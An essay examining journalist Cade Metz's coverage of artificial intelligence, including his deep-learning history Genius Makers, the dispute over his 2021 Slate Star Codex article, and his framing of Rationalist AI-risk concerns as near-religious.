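# Cade Metz's reporting on artificial intelligence: its critics, its defenders and its influence

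## What has Cade Metz reported, and how good is his history of deep learning?

Cade Metz is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence for The New York Times. He also wrote *Genius Makers* (2021), a history of deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems. In deep learning, engineers train a large artificial neural network on data instead of writing out rules. Book reviewers mostly liked his access to sources and his storytelling. Members of the Rationalist community, which grew up around blogs about how to reason well and has long worried about AI, accuse him of misrepresenting them, above all in a 2021 article about the blog Slate Star Codex. Some researchers who study the present harms of AI object to which people coverage like his features most prominently.

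Metz majored in English at Duke, where he also took mathematics and programming courses. He interned at IBM as a programmer and graduated in 1994, according to the Duke English Department's *Cade Metz, Duke English Alum, Technology Correspondent* (2021). He then worked for about a decade at PC Magazine, became US editor of The Register, a British technology news site, and moved to Wired, where he began to cover AI. The Times hired him for its San Francisco bureau in 2017, after six years at Wired. In the announcement, which Roush reprinted in *NY Times hires Metz to cover emerging tech*, the business editor told colleagues that Metz "reads technical papers for fun". The Computer History Museum's undated profile, *Cade Metz*, lists his title as technology correspondent. He was still covering AI in late April 2026, when he appeared on The Headlines to report from the California courthouse hearing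 Elon Musk's case against Sam Altman and OpenAI, according to *Cade Metz* on the podcast index StationLM.

Reporters who cover AI for years do most of their work by talking to people, because AI companies publish what suits them and much of what matters happens in meetings that leave no public record. A reporter who has known the founders for a long time gets calls returned and hears of deals and departures early. But founders choose whom they talk to, so a reporter who depends on them has something to lose by writing an unfriendly story. Even a reporter who isn't worried about losing access will tend to see the field as a story about founders after spending the week talking to them. Metz defends this view. In a 2025 podcast conversation, summarised in Wharton's *The People Behind the Machines*, he argued that to understand where AI is going, one has to know who built it and what they believed.

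His news reporting is some evidence on whether access to his subjects has made him gentle with them. In April 2024 Metz and four colleagues published an investigation into how AI companies get their training data. Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024) lists him first among the authors and quotes their finding that companies including OpenAI, Google and Meta "cut corners, ignored corporate policies and debated bending the law". Slashdot's *Did OpenAI, Google and Meta 'Cut Corners' to Harvest AI Training Data?* describes how OpenAI ran out of English-language training text in 2021 and built a speech-recognition tool to transcribe the audio of YouTube videos. YouTube prohibits using its videos in applications independent of the platform, and three people with knowledge of the conversations told the Times that some OpenAI employees had discussed whether the plan might break its rules.

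Three months later Metz reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and houses its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023, and told the board, but did not tell the public, reasoning that nobody had stolen information about customers or partners. This account comes from Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), a Reuters story that credits the Times. Fortune (2024), which also credits the Times, adds that the company did not alert the FBI because it did not think the hacker had ties to a foreign government. After the breach Leopold Aschenbrenner, a program manager at OpenAI, sent the board a memo saying that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from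 stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024.

Neither of these is a story that a captive reporter would be likely to write. OpenAI had kept the breach from the public for more than a year, and the data investigation embarrassed three of the companies whose cooperation Metz most needs. But the YouTube detail came from insiders, so it is a product of access too, if access to employees more than to founders. (His best-known exclusive, the 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton explained leaving Google, came from a man whom Metz had already made the hero of a book.)

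The Times also has its own legal dispute over the subject of the data investigation. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had trained their models on millions of its articles, according to The New Indian Express' *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). The case is still open. ABC News' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) reports that the administration took OpenAI's side in September 2026. Two months later, Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling that can settle a claim without a trial. Times articles about OpenAI include a sentence disclosing the suit. The conflict of interest is the newspaper's, not Metz's personally,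 but readers can fairly note that the April 2024 investigation examined much the same conduct that his employer was suing over.

### *Genius Makers*

Metz was already working on the book when the Times hired him. In the 2017 description that Roush gives, it was a narrative about a small group of AI researchers who were changing technology after moving into the world's biggest companies. The book followed that plan almost exactly when it came out on 16 March 2021, with the subtitle *The Mavericks Who Brought AI to Google, Facebook, and the World*.

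A neural network is software loosely modelled on the neurons of the brain. It passes signals through many layers of simple units, and it is trained by showing it examples and adjusting the connections between the units until the outputs are right. Researchers had the basic idea in the 1950s, but the results were disappointing for most of the next half century. Metz argues that the idea was more premature than wrong, because neural networks need huge amounts of data and processing power, and for decades nobody had either. As the Los Angeles Times' *AI's humble beginnings and potentially sinister future* retells his account, the users of Google and Facebook later supplied the data for free, and new chips for video games turned out to suit the calculations. A few stubborn people kept working on the idea in the meantime, chiefly Hinton, who worked in Toronto, and Yann LeCun, who later went to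 Facebook. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory DeepMind, is another central figure in Metz's account.

The turning point of the story is 2012, when Hinton and two graduate students showed that a deep network could recognise objects in pictures better than the best existing systems. The largest technology companies then secretly bid against one another for the three of them. According to Wharton, Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million because he preferred to work at Google, even if a rival might have offered more.

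Metz's method is clearer in his story of Chris Brockett, which muellerfreitag retells in a newsletter review also titled *Genius Makers*. Brockett, a computational linguist, had spent nearly seven years writing down rules of language for computers to apply. In the early 2000s he realised that new machine-learning methods, which picked up their patterns from data, would make all of that work useless. He had a panic attack so severe that colleagues took it for a heart attack and rushed him to hospital. "I saw a future where I wasn't involved," he said later. A textbook takes some pages to explain that learned patterns were about to displace handwritten rules. Metz explains it through Brockett's experience, in a way a general reader will remember.

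Reviewers liked *Genius Makers*, Metz's history of deep learning. Kirkus Reviews gave it a star and called it a must-read. Library Journal also starred it and praised its "vivid detail", according to an extract on Penguin Random House's page for the book. The Los Angeles Times reviewer thought it close to essential for policymakers, judges and police, and stressed that readers don't need a science degree to follow it. The Washington Post's reviewer, excerpted on the review aggregator Book Marks, commended Metz for avoiding both algorithmic detail and hyperbole.

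The most useful praise for *Genius Makers* comes from Gilbey's (2021) review in Times Higher Education. Gilbey had met and interviewed at least four of the people in the book and recognised them all in Metz's portraits. Gilbey inferred that the wider narrative was probably just as accurate, and expected later historians to treat the material, from more than 400 interviews over eight years, as "a seam of pure gold". The inference is reasonable for the people and the scenes but weaker for the technical history, since a writer can capture a scientist's manner and still misjudge which of the scientist's ideas will matter.

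The reviewers said less about the book's faults, and they disagreed about them. The Washington Post noted that Metz leaves people out and overlooks contributions, but said this would bother only readers who already knew the story. muellerfreitag, who has met many of the protagonists, found few revelations in it for insiders. James Fallows, in the Times's own Book Review, observed that the book is more about the people than about the technology or "its good and bad effects".

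The Financial Times went furthest in its criticism. Its reviewer admired the access and the research but complained that Metz hardly explores the most contentious issues in the depth they deserve. According to the review, he raises the "sea of dudes" problem, the scarcity of women in the field, without fully spelling out its consequences. He doesn't press the leading researchers hard enough on the limits of their models or on how much energy they consume. He also largely fails to challenge their ambition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental tasks. This is a predictable risk of reporting based on close access to its subjects.

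Two other reviewers read the book's treatment of ethics quite differently. Gilbey wrote that Metz "doesn't pull his punches" on deepfakes, election manipulation and racist products, and explains how these problems arose. The Los Angeles Times reports that Metz describes how a Google network labelled Black people as gorillas, and how a filter meant to catch pornography wrongly flagged far more pictures of Black people than of white people. Metz traces such failures partly to a field that is overwhelmingly white and male. The book does cover ethics, then, so the complaint has to be that it lacks depth. The complaint about women looks stronger. Kirkus, in a rave review, describes the cast as "brilliant men (mostly)", and a book that explains a technology through its makers will reproduce any imbalance among them unless the author seeks out less prominent people.

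The two newspapers seem to contradict each other on AGI. The Los Angeles Times found that Metz "clearly sides with" those who think AGI may never arrive, or not for a long time. Both newspapers can be right, because an author can let believers in AGI talk without questioning their claims and still make clear that he doesn't share their view.

### Did the book miss scaling?

The sharpest technical objection to *Genius Makers* came from outside the book reviews and concerns scaling, the practice of improving models by using more data, more computing power and larger networks. In May 2020, almost ten months before the book appeared, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor. It was meant partly to show that a single network, trained only to continue text, could attempt many different tasks after seeing a few examples of each. If such improvement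 continued, then scaling was the most important development in the field, and a history that didn't say so was already out of date when it was published.

A commenter on LessWrong, the Rationalists' main forum, made this case beneath ZMD's *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, the transcript of a March 2024 conversation. The commenter is apparently Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist and early advocate of scaling, since another commenter in the thread refers readers to "Gwern's comment" for more on Metz. The commenter asks how Metz could have "so totally missed the scaling revolution" while talking to so many of the right people, and answers that Metz hears only what he expects to hear. As further evidence, the commenter cites an interview Metz conducted in August 2020 without showing any curiosity about GPT-3.

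Metz explains the return of neural networks by the growth in data and computing power, but he seems not to have considered that still more of both might keep improving them. The Kirkus reviewer concluded from the book that a deep-learning computer "accomplishes a single task", so a chess champion could not play *Jeopardy!*. That was a fair description of most systems in 2017 but a poor one of GPT-3. The Kirkus, Los Angeles Times and Times Higher Education reviews don't mention GPT-3, which would be odd if Metz had emphasized it.

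The claim that he should have found it obvious is weaker, and the best evidence against it comes from Branwen's own essays. Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, wrote that OpenAI released GPT-3 "to remarkably little interest from researchers". Gwern (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalled much scoffing at the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on benchmarks, and described the consensus at the time as "a disappointing paper". Opinion reversed over the next half year, as people tried the model themselves and the paper won an award. By then it was about the end of November 2020, less than four months before publication, and authors have usually finished work on a hardback by that stage. A reporter who called researchers in the summer of 2020 would mostly have heard that GPT-3 was a disappointment.

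Metz could draw on more than the views of the field at large, though. He had sources among the people building these systems, and OpenAI had just spent a great deal of money acting on the opposite view. This is the strongest part of the objection. The August 2020 interview adds little to it, since Metz was there to ask about Slate Star Codex and its circle.

The diagnosis that Metz can't take in what people tell him also fits badly with what he was saying when the book came out. In an interview printed alongside Gilbey's review, he worried about systems that could generate "tweets, blog posts and articles that look like the real thing". So he had noticed that machines were learning to write, but he treated it as a disinformation problem. He seems to have paid less attention to why they had suddenly improved, a plausible mistake for a writer who by 2017 had settled on a book about people,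 and about Google and Facebook. His account had changed by the 2025 conversation at Wharton, where he said that Google had the talent, data and computing power but spread them over overlapping projects, while the much smaller OpenAI put its resources into a single bet.

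## Was his 2021 article on Slate Star Codex fair?

Slate Star Codex was a blog that a Bay Area psychiatrist wrote from 2013 to 2020 as Scott Alexander, his first and middle names. His essays covered medicine, philosophy, politics and AI, and many people in the technology industry read them. The blog was also a gathering place for the Rationalists, who have long feared that AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

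Metz started work on an article about the blog in the first half of 2020. Alexander wrote in *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021) that the original pitch was that he had warned about the coronavirus very early and told people to wear masks before this was standard advice. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knew Metz through Metz's reporting on quantum computing and spent hours on the phone with him. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius* (2020), Aaronson recalled telling Rationalists who had begun to fear a takedown that Metz's intentions were good.

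Then Metz told Alexander that he had found his surname and would print it. In June Alexander deleted the blog, which ran to several million words, and left a single post explaining why. In it he wrote that Metz had told him to expect a mostly positive piece (quoted in Lewis-Kraus, 2020). Alexander says 513,000 people read the post. About 8,000 people signed a petition asking the Times to respect his wishes, according to Aaronson's *A grand anticlimax* (2021). Metz later wrote that he woke up to online abuse and that readers of the blog had shared his address and phone number on Twitter.

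No article appeared that summer. Alexander resigned from his clinic, set up his own practice, and in January 2021 started a new blog under his full name, Scott Siskind. On 13 February the Times published Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space".

People who argued about it afterwards were often arguing about different things. Tanner Greer (2021), in *The Framers and the Framed*, counted seven separate disputes, and three of them bear directly on Metz: whether it was right to expose the name, whether the article misrepresented its subject, and, if it did, why. Greer thinks Metz was wrong about the name and wrong about the blog but doubts that he meant any harm. (Greer isn't neutral about the name, since he helped to organise the petition.)

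### Should Metz have printed the name?

Alexander wanted secrecy mainly because of his patients. Psychiatrists try to keep their own lives out of the treatment, and he thought that patients who could read his daily opinions, including those on psychiatry, would form too personal a relationship with him. Mentors had given him the same advice. He was also afraid of stalkers. Greer adds that devoted fans or enemies might turn up at the office looking for treatment.

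Metz gave his side to the Rationalist blogger Zack M. Davis in March 2024. He argued that Alexander was worth writing about because he was influential, and pointed out that OpenAI had recently mentioned Slate Star Codex in its response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Metz said that a newspaper withholds facts about such a person only for a really good reason, such as the person being in a war zone or in real danger. The ethics of psychiatry, he said of Alexander, were "his issue, not mine". He added that Alexander's full name was hardly a secret, since he had found it in less than five minutes.

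The five-minute point is weaker than it looks because Metz started from the blog and looked for the doctor, whereas a patient would start from the doctor's name and have a much harder time finding the blog. A commenter beneath the interview made this objection, and it seems right, since a Times profile would have come up for anyone who searched for the surname. Alexander admitted in the farewell post that he hadn't always guarded the name well, but wrote that he had done better than to "have it get printed in the New York Times". The MetaFilter user Sokka shot first (2021) reproduced this remark in *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex*.

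Commenters in the same thread made better arguments for Metz. One suggested that patients may have a legitimate interest in what their psychiatrist publishes, because most of them can't judge the quality of therapy. Another thought a newspaper would look bad if it profiled a mysterious figure and a reader then found his name with two searches. Metz came close to the second argument when he told Davis that the Times stops serving its purpose if it leaves out the obvious.

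Critics also accuse the Times of inconsistency. Robby Soave, in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* (2021), writes that the paper had recently honoured requests for anonymity in roughly similar situations, but he doesn't name the cases there, so the charge is hard to assess. LessWrong commenters pointed out that a newspaper can write about Charlie Sheen's influence on film without mentioning that he is legally Carlos Estévez. The comparison shows that readers can follow someone's public work without knowing his legal name, but not that the Times protects secrets, because Sheen's legal name isn't one. If the Times had spared other pseudonymous writers who had no more to fear than Alexander did, it wasn't following the rule Metz described; otherwise, the rule was harsh but consistent.

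Alexander seems to have the better case overall. When Davis asked what public interest there was in the surname, Metz explained how influential the blogger was, which is a reason to write about the blog. He never identified anything readers would learn from the name. But Metz wasn't solely responsible for the decision, since he described it as the newspaper's view as well as his own and recalled "countless discussions". The Times also never carried out the threat. Alexander had already published the name himself when the article appeared, although he says he did so to stop living under the threat of exposure.

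### Was the article accurate?

The argument over accuracy has centred on two sentences about Charles Murray, the social scientist who co-wrote *The Bell Curve*. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with" Murray in one post, and described Murray as the proponent of a link between race and IQ. He then wrote that Alexander had pointed out in another post that Murray believed Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

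The post behind the first sentence was about poverty, not race. Alexander doubted that retraining programmes could rescue people who had lost out in the economy. His example was a proposal to teach a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker to code. He wrote that Murray shared this doubt and that Murray's solution was a guaranteed basic income, "and I guess that's mine too".

In his reply to the Times, Alexander was a little too kind to himself when he described the post as agreeing with Murray that poverty was bad. In the paragraph he reprints, he denies only that he or Murray would reduce *all* class differences to heredity, and he suspects that Murray isn't hopeful about the trucker's children either. Aaronson, who is on Alexander's side, calls the position "hereditarian leftism". So the two men shared some pessimism about inherited ability, which is closer to the subject of *The Bell Curve* than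 Alexander's reply suggests, though their view was about class.

Each of Metz's sentences is true on its own, but a reader who sees them together will almost certainly conclude that Alexander agrees with Murray about race. The first sentence identifies Murray only by his work on race and IQ, so that seems to be what Alexander agrees with, and the second describes Murray's views on it. Metz could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding a few words about a basic income to the first sentence.

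When Davis put this to him, Metz replied that what he had written was true and that people could interpret it in different ways. He added that Alexander and his community often discussed race and intelligence, that there was a "dancing around those areas", and that the story rested on a great deal of reporting, not all of which was printed. In effect, he was saying that the implication was right. Some outside evidence supports that defence. Around the time of the article, screenshots circulated of a 2014 email attributed to Alexander, in which he reportedly found much of value in the writing of neoreactionaries, an anti-democratic online movement. Alexander declined to comment when the journalist Eric Newcomer asked whether he contested the email, and Topher Brennan told Newcomer that the screenshots were "100% real", according to *Weekend reading*.

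Even if the implication was correct, Metz offered his readers a post about job retraining as evidence for a claim about race, and anyone who clicked through would have found that it didn't support the claim. Unpublished reporting can reassure an editor, but readers can't check it. Metz also had more honest material available. Soave notes that Alexander had compared giving money to poor people abroad with joining Black Lives Matter activism, and had judged the donation a far more efficient way to fight racism. Plenty of Times readers would have disliked that opinion, and Metz could have quoted it in context.

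Aaronson lists 14 complaints about the article but doesn't accuse Metz of making any false statements. He objects that Metz insinuates through word choice and omission. Aaronson may have conceded too much. Metz wrote that James Damore, whom Google fired over a 2017 memo, had attributed the shortage of women in technical jobs to "biological differences, not anything else". Soave points out that Damore had hedged, with phrases such as "may in part explain". Metz's description of the memo is plainly wrong, so he can't defend it by saying that his words were true.

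Most of the other complaints are about context. Metz reported that Alexander had compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander says that he meant a particular group, which he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that years before Metz read the post, he had crossed out the line and asked people to stop quoting it. Metz also placed the sentence "The voices also included white supremacists and neo-fascists" between two remarks by the economist David Friedman. A commenter under Greer's essay, evidently Friedman himself, complained that a careless reader would take that sentence for a paraphrase of his words.

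The omissions are more revealing, because Aaronson says he told Metz about all the points he lists. Metz left out that several Rationalists had been right about the pandemic early on, although Metz had told Aaronson in June that this was partly why he wanted to write the piece. He also left out that Alexander had talked some of his readers out of voting for Donald Trump, even though the article gave a lot of space to the idea that Rationalism is a path to the far right.

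### What did Kelsey Piper tell him?

The article portrays Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and Rationalist, as having an odd idea of reporting. Metz wrote that she "felt that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair" and wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right".

Piper gave Davis a different account. She said she and Metz had been discussing whether Slate Star Codex was a gateway to right-wing extremism. She had told him that she wasn't a fan of journalism that finds one person on each side and stops there, because a journalist's duty is to work out what is true. She suggested ways to check, including the blog's annual reader survey, surveys of other populations and traffic to right-wing websites.

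Metz's version keeps parts of hers but omits the question she was trying to answer. That omission makes her suggestion for testing one factual claim sound like a silly demand for statistical proof that a whole side is right. Her suggestion was practical, since about 7,000 people took the survey, by Greer's figure. But although a survey of current readers can show what they believe, it can't easily show whether the blog led them to believe it.

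Metz insists that the paraphrase was fair. In an October 2025 conversation that Davis recorded, Metz said he had told Piper exactly what the sentence would say, she had approved it, and she was "clearly under pressure" when she objected after publication. In her statement to Davis, Piper doesn't say whether she approved the wording. If she did, Metz followed a careful procedure and can't fairly be accused of springing the sentence on her. But as Davis replied, people do agree to a sentence on the phone and notice only later what it leaves out, and Metz knew the missing context when his readers didn't.

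### Was it a hit piece?

Alexander believes the Times misrepresented him in retaliation. People he describes as "in the know" had warned him that the paper would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse, to punish him for embarrassing it. He suspected that Metz hadn't wanted to write the article and asked readers to leave Metz alone. Soave called the article a "lazy hit piece" and thought the Times was defending its role as gatekeeper against new rivals.

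Elizabeth Spiers, in *My New Band Is* (2021), thought this implausible. In a passage that Greer quotes, she argues that most people at the Times had never heard of the blog, that the reporter was probably busy with six other stories and his own family, and that nobody there was planning how to get Scott Alexander. Lewis-Kraus, who had written for the Times Magazine, had already dismissed the idea of an order from above as ludicrous. Both know newsrooms from the inside, so they are better informed about how stories come about and perhaps also more inclined to sympathise with reporters.

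Greer accepts Spiers's argument but doesn't think it excuses the result. He explains the article by framing, meaning that the writer's choice of what a story is about decides what he includes, omits and stresses. A reporter has to simplify first when deciding whom to talk to and what to ask, and again when fitting what he has learned into a short article. Somebody who expects an internet subculture to be a recruiting ground for the right will look for links to the right and will find some. On this account, strong expectations, a deadline and a superficial knowledge of the Rationalists were enough to produce Metz's article.

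Greer also blames the Times itself, but with thinner evidence. He relies on the recollection of one former movie editor, who worked on a different desk from Metz and described having to plan a "narrative" for a beat a year in advance and then find stories to fit. Matthew Yglesias, one of the article's critics, made a related claim in 2022. He said the Times had decided to cover technology as a centre of power that needed taking down a peg, in a style that was always oppositional and sometimes unfair. When Davis read the claim to him, Metz answered that Yglesias "wasn't there", and that newspapers have always had to choose which stories to cover.

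Will Wilkinson, whom Greer lists among the paper's defenders, offered a milder explanation that fits the order of events well. When a man destroys his life's work because a reporter knows his surname, he looks as if he is hiding something, and a competent reporter will wonder what. Metz would then look for whatever might upset a patient or an employer, and he would find the posts on feminism and Murray. Alexander had written in January 2021 that the article probably didn't start out as a hit piece, and that the interviews turned to people who disliked him only after the deletion. Retaliation would produce the same sequence. But Metz's article also praises the blog as "erudite, funny, strange and astoundingly verbose", and the line that most annoyed Aaronson, which says that when Metz approached Alexander to discuss the blog "it vanished", suggests curiosity about the deletion. Wilkinson's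 account, with some of Greer's, seems likelier than revenge. It explains why Metz looked for the Murray material, but it doesn't excuse how he used it.

Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker article is the best evidence against the common claim that rationalists would have hated any critical article. He criticised them too, and Greer reports that most of the blog's readers accepted the piece as fair even where they disagreed with it. Aaronson preferred it partly because Lewis-Kraus quoted Alexander a few sentences at a time, while Metz quoted fragments. Metz told Davis that The New Yorker hadn't been fair to *his* point of view, which is a reminder that the people in a story are poor judges of its fairness. Still, Lewis-Kraus showed that a writer could be sceptical of this community and describe its ideas in a form its members recognised.

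The LessWrong commenter who raised the scaling objection has a less charitable theory, that Metz doesn't take in ideas at all. The commenter cites Metz's August 2020 interview with Michael Vassar, who once ran the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with advanced AI. Vassar asked what Metz had thought of Alexander's long posts on neoreaction. Metz had read them, but instead of answering he asked about the investor Peter Thiel and his relationship with Curtis Yarvin, a neoreactionary writer. The commenter compares this to running a keyword filter over people's names.

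This has some merit. The posts in question criticised neoreaction, but a reporter who maps who knows whom will record them as a connection to the movement rather than as an argument against it. However, reporters often keep their opinions from the people they interview, and Metz was asking Vassar about relationships that Vassar knew at first hand. Aaronson's experience also suggests a different fault, since Metz listened to him for hours and then left out most of what he said.

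Many Rationalists concluded from the affair that they shouldn't talk to Metz. Davis's friends told him that talking to journalists could make sense, but not to Metz, whom they called "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". Aaronson wrote that he would talk to Metz again, but changed his mind after reading his commenters' arguments. The advice is understandable from people who feel that their help was used against their friends, but it leaves Metz more dependent on outsiders and on members who have fallen out with the community. By 2025 he was writing a book about the Rationalists, and he told Davis that somebody refused to speak to him almost every day, which he called "cult-like behavior".

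Davis has kept talking to Metz, including about a 2025 article on the Rationalists' Berkeley campus, Lighthaven. He records the conversations and has asked Metz to do any fact-checking by email, so that he can think about each sentence before approving it and both of them have a copy of what he said.

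## Does he report fears about AI as arguments or as a faith?

Metz's article on Lighthaven was published on 4 August 2025 as "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". Lighthaven is an old hotel in Berkeley that Rationalists bought and now use as a conference centre and unofficial headquarters. Metz calls it "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence" in a passage reprinted in The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*. He writes that the Rationalists expect AI to give people a better life if it doesn't destroy humanity first. According to SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025), the article also covers the movement's origins, its readings from a long series of essays by its founding thinker, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a winter solstice gathering with group singing.

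Some of the religious vocabulary comes from the people Metz quotes. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, asks how much more "cult-y" the movement would have to be to count as a cult, and answers "Not much". He adds that cultish religions get people to ignore present problems and focus on "some fantastical future". But Metz himself uses the word "temple" and calls the Rationalists' concerns about AI "near-religious". He may not have chosen "Techno-Religion" in the headline, since editors usually write newspaper headlines.

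His critics think the article barely explains why anyone believes AI could be catastrophic. A LessWrong commenter granted that the public deserves to hear how an internet movement influenced DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but complained that Metz doesn't treat whether the movement is right as part of the story. SFist and The Nerd Reich both describe the article without giving a reason for the fear, so if Metz offered one, it seems to have made little impression on them.

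### What did Davis object to?

Davis discussed the article with Metz on 12 August and published the transcript as *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*. He first objected that "near-religious" was editorialising in a news article, and that "their concerns about AI" would have been just as informative. Metz replied that he writes for laypeople and has to combine what many sources tell him, and that Google wouldn't agree with every word of an article about Google either. He also said that Rationalists describe themselves in the same language or stronger.

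There is some basis for this. Raymond Arnold, who founded the solstice gathering and helps to run Lighthaven, has called himself a "village priest", according to Religion News Service's *At Bay Area's Secular Solstice, Rationalists grapple with AI doomsday*. A LessWrong user called the event the most "Church Service shaped thing" they had ever seen that wasn't a church service. But Arnold was describing his role and the user was describing a ritual, while Metz applied his adjective to the community's *concerns*. People can hold a ritual about a danger that they believe in for ordinary reasons.

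Davis thought the accompanying audio commentary was worse than the article. In it, Metz said that many in Silicon Valley expect AI to match the human brain soon, although "we have no hard evidence that will happen". He called this "an argument based on faith". Davis objected that these people had written hundreds of thousands of words of careful argument. A reporter could disagree with the arguments, quote experts who reject them, or suspect their authors of fooling themselves, without calling the arguments faith.

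Metz answered that nobody knows how to get from today's technology to a machine like that, yet people were saying it would happen in a year or two. He said his job was to explain that gap in plain language. When Davis asked whether he understood the difference between an uncertain argument and a leap of faith, Metz said "I didn't say that", although he had used the words "leap of faith" earlier in the conversation.

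In 2025 nobody could lay out the remaining steps, and readers needed to know that. But faith normally means believing something without waiting for evidence, and the people Metz described were extrapolating from evidence, perhaps badly. Davis told him that his spoken explanation would have been great in the article.

As an example of such evidence, Davis cited METR, a research group that measures AI systems by how long their tasks would take a person. METR had found that the length of task the systems could complete was doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that the same group had found AI tools slowing programmers down, and that trends sometimes stop. Both are reasonable objections to an extrapolation, which rather supports Davis, since Metz was now disputing an argument on its evidence. (Metz also said that the trend lines were logarithmic and not exponential, and Davis let it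 pass, but anything that doubles every seven months is growing exponentially.)

Davis then brought up Hinton, who had put the existential threat above 50% and clearly hadn't got the idea from Rationalist fiction. Metz said he had pushed back on much of what Hinton told him, and that many of Hinton's students disagree with him. He said very experienced people "completely disagree on what is happening", but the Rationalists had driven a lot of it and readers needed to know about them. Davis answered that if there are clever people on both sides, a reporter who describes only one side's view as faith has taken a side. Metz replied that he was "pointing out a key part of the debate".

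One commenter partly defended the religious vocabulary, arguing that many Times readers are religious and may take "near-religious" to suggest a morally demanding concern with the end of the world. Only a Rationalist, the commenter thought, would assume that it means "irrational". But the commenter also suspected that a reporter who wanted to needle Rationalists while looking even-handed would choose exactly this metaphor. The defence might work for the article, but it doesn't work for the audio commentary, where Metz mentioned faith straight after saying that there was no hard evidence.

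Metz also uses religious language about AI researchers, not only about people who fear AI. In *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed* (2026), he reported from AGI House, a San Francisco group house for AI researchers, and wrote that researchers increasingly insist they are building a more powerful species "or even a new God". Jeremy Nixon, a founder of the house, compared AI's capabilities to the Second Coming, and the head of a company that tests AI systems said that people talk matter-of-factly about building a "machine God". The religious angle is better supported here than in the Lighthaven article because most of it came from the people he interviewed.

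### Is the comparison with religion fair?

Other writers had made the same comparison independently of Metz. The philosopher Émile Torres, who left evangelical Christianity for transhumanism and later left that too, coined the acronym TESCREAL with Timnit Gebru in 2023 for a bundle of futuristic movements that includes Rationalism. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* sets out Torres's case that the bundle is a secular religion. Torres argues that it promises immortality and an end to suffering, that the singularity, when AI overtakes human intelligence, resembles the Rapture, and that freezing the dead offers a kind of resurrection. Torres includes both the people who fear AI and those who want to speed it up in this faith, and calls their quarrel a "clash of eschatologies".

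*Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an extract from Epstein's book on technology as a religion, argues that the technology world repeats religious patterns because people evolved them to cope with anxiety about death and the future. Epstein's clearest example is Way of the Future, a church that the engineer Anthony Levandowski registered for the worship of an AI godhead, but it tells us little about the Rationalists. The example from LessWrong is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures those who failed to help create it. Epstein treats it as a belief community larger than Levandowski's church, but also reports that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, and communities don't usually ban discussion of their doctrines. Metz quotes Epstein, so their accounts aren't fully independent.

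The Nerd Reich, which had long argued that Silicon Valley was inventing cults, welcomed Metz's article as confirmation. SFist thought he had been too kind and was surprised that he never mentioned the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the Rationalists and whose members allegedly killed several people. The Times had covered the group at length a month earlier.

Some people who study these movements don't accept the comparison. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the TESCREAL idea is highly polemical and leaves out other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist writer, objected to being grouped with the investor Marc Andreessen, because Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many of Brennan's friends think it could kill everyone. Brennan did concede some resemblance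 between the groups, saying that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

Even if Torres is right about all the parallels, it wouldn't follow that AI is safe. How a group gathers and talks is evidence about the group, but whether AI could escape human control depends on how the technology works. In *Book Review*, a discussion of Tom Chivers's book about the Rationalists, Aaronson separates the question of whether they are a nerdy doomsday cult from whether they might be right anyway.

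The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the best reply in a talk, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). He imagines visitors who make an irrefutable case that a UFO is coming. In the passage that (Roughly) Daily quotes, they also wear robes and beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so we would judge from experience that they are a cult, however good their arguments sound. Most of Metz's readers can't assess a technical argument, so they do have to rely on clues like these. But Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recounts that Cegłowski also attacked the reasoning, arguing for instance that intelligence isn't a single quantity that someone can increase, and that even Stephen Hawking couldn't have talked a cat into a carrier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, could therefore answer the talk point by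 point.

Clues about a group also become less useful once outsiders share its worry, and reporters can no longer present the fear of AI as one community's belief. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western AI companies, have asked the US government to help pace AI progress. MIRI's *The Problem* points out that US senators have convened a forum on guarding against doomsday scenarios, and that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has acknowledged how loudly researchers are raising the alarm.

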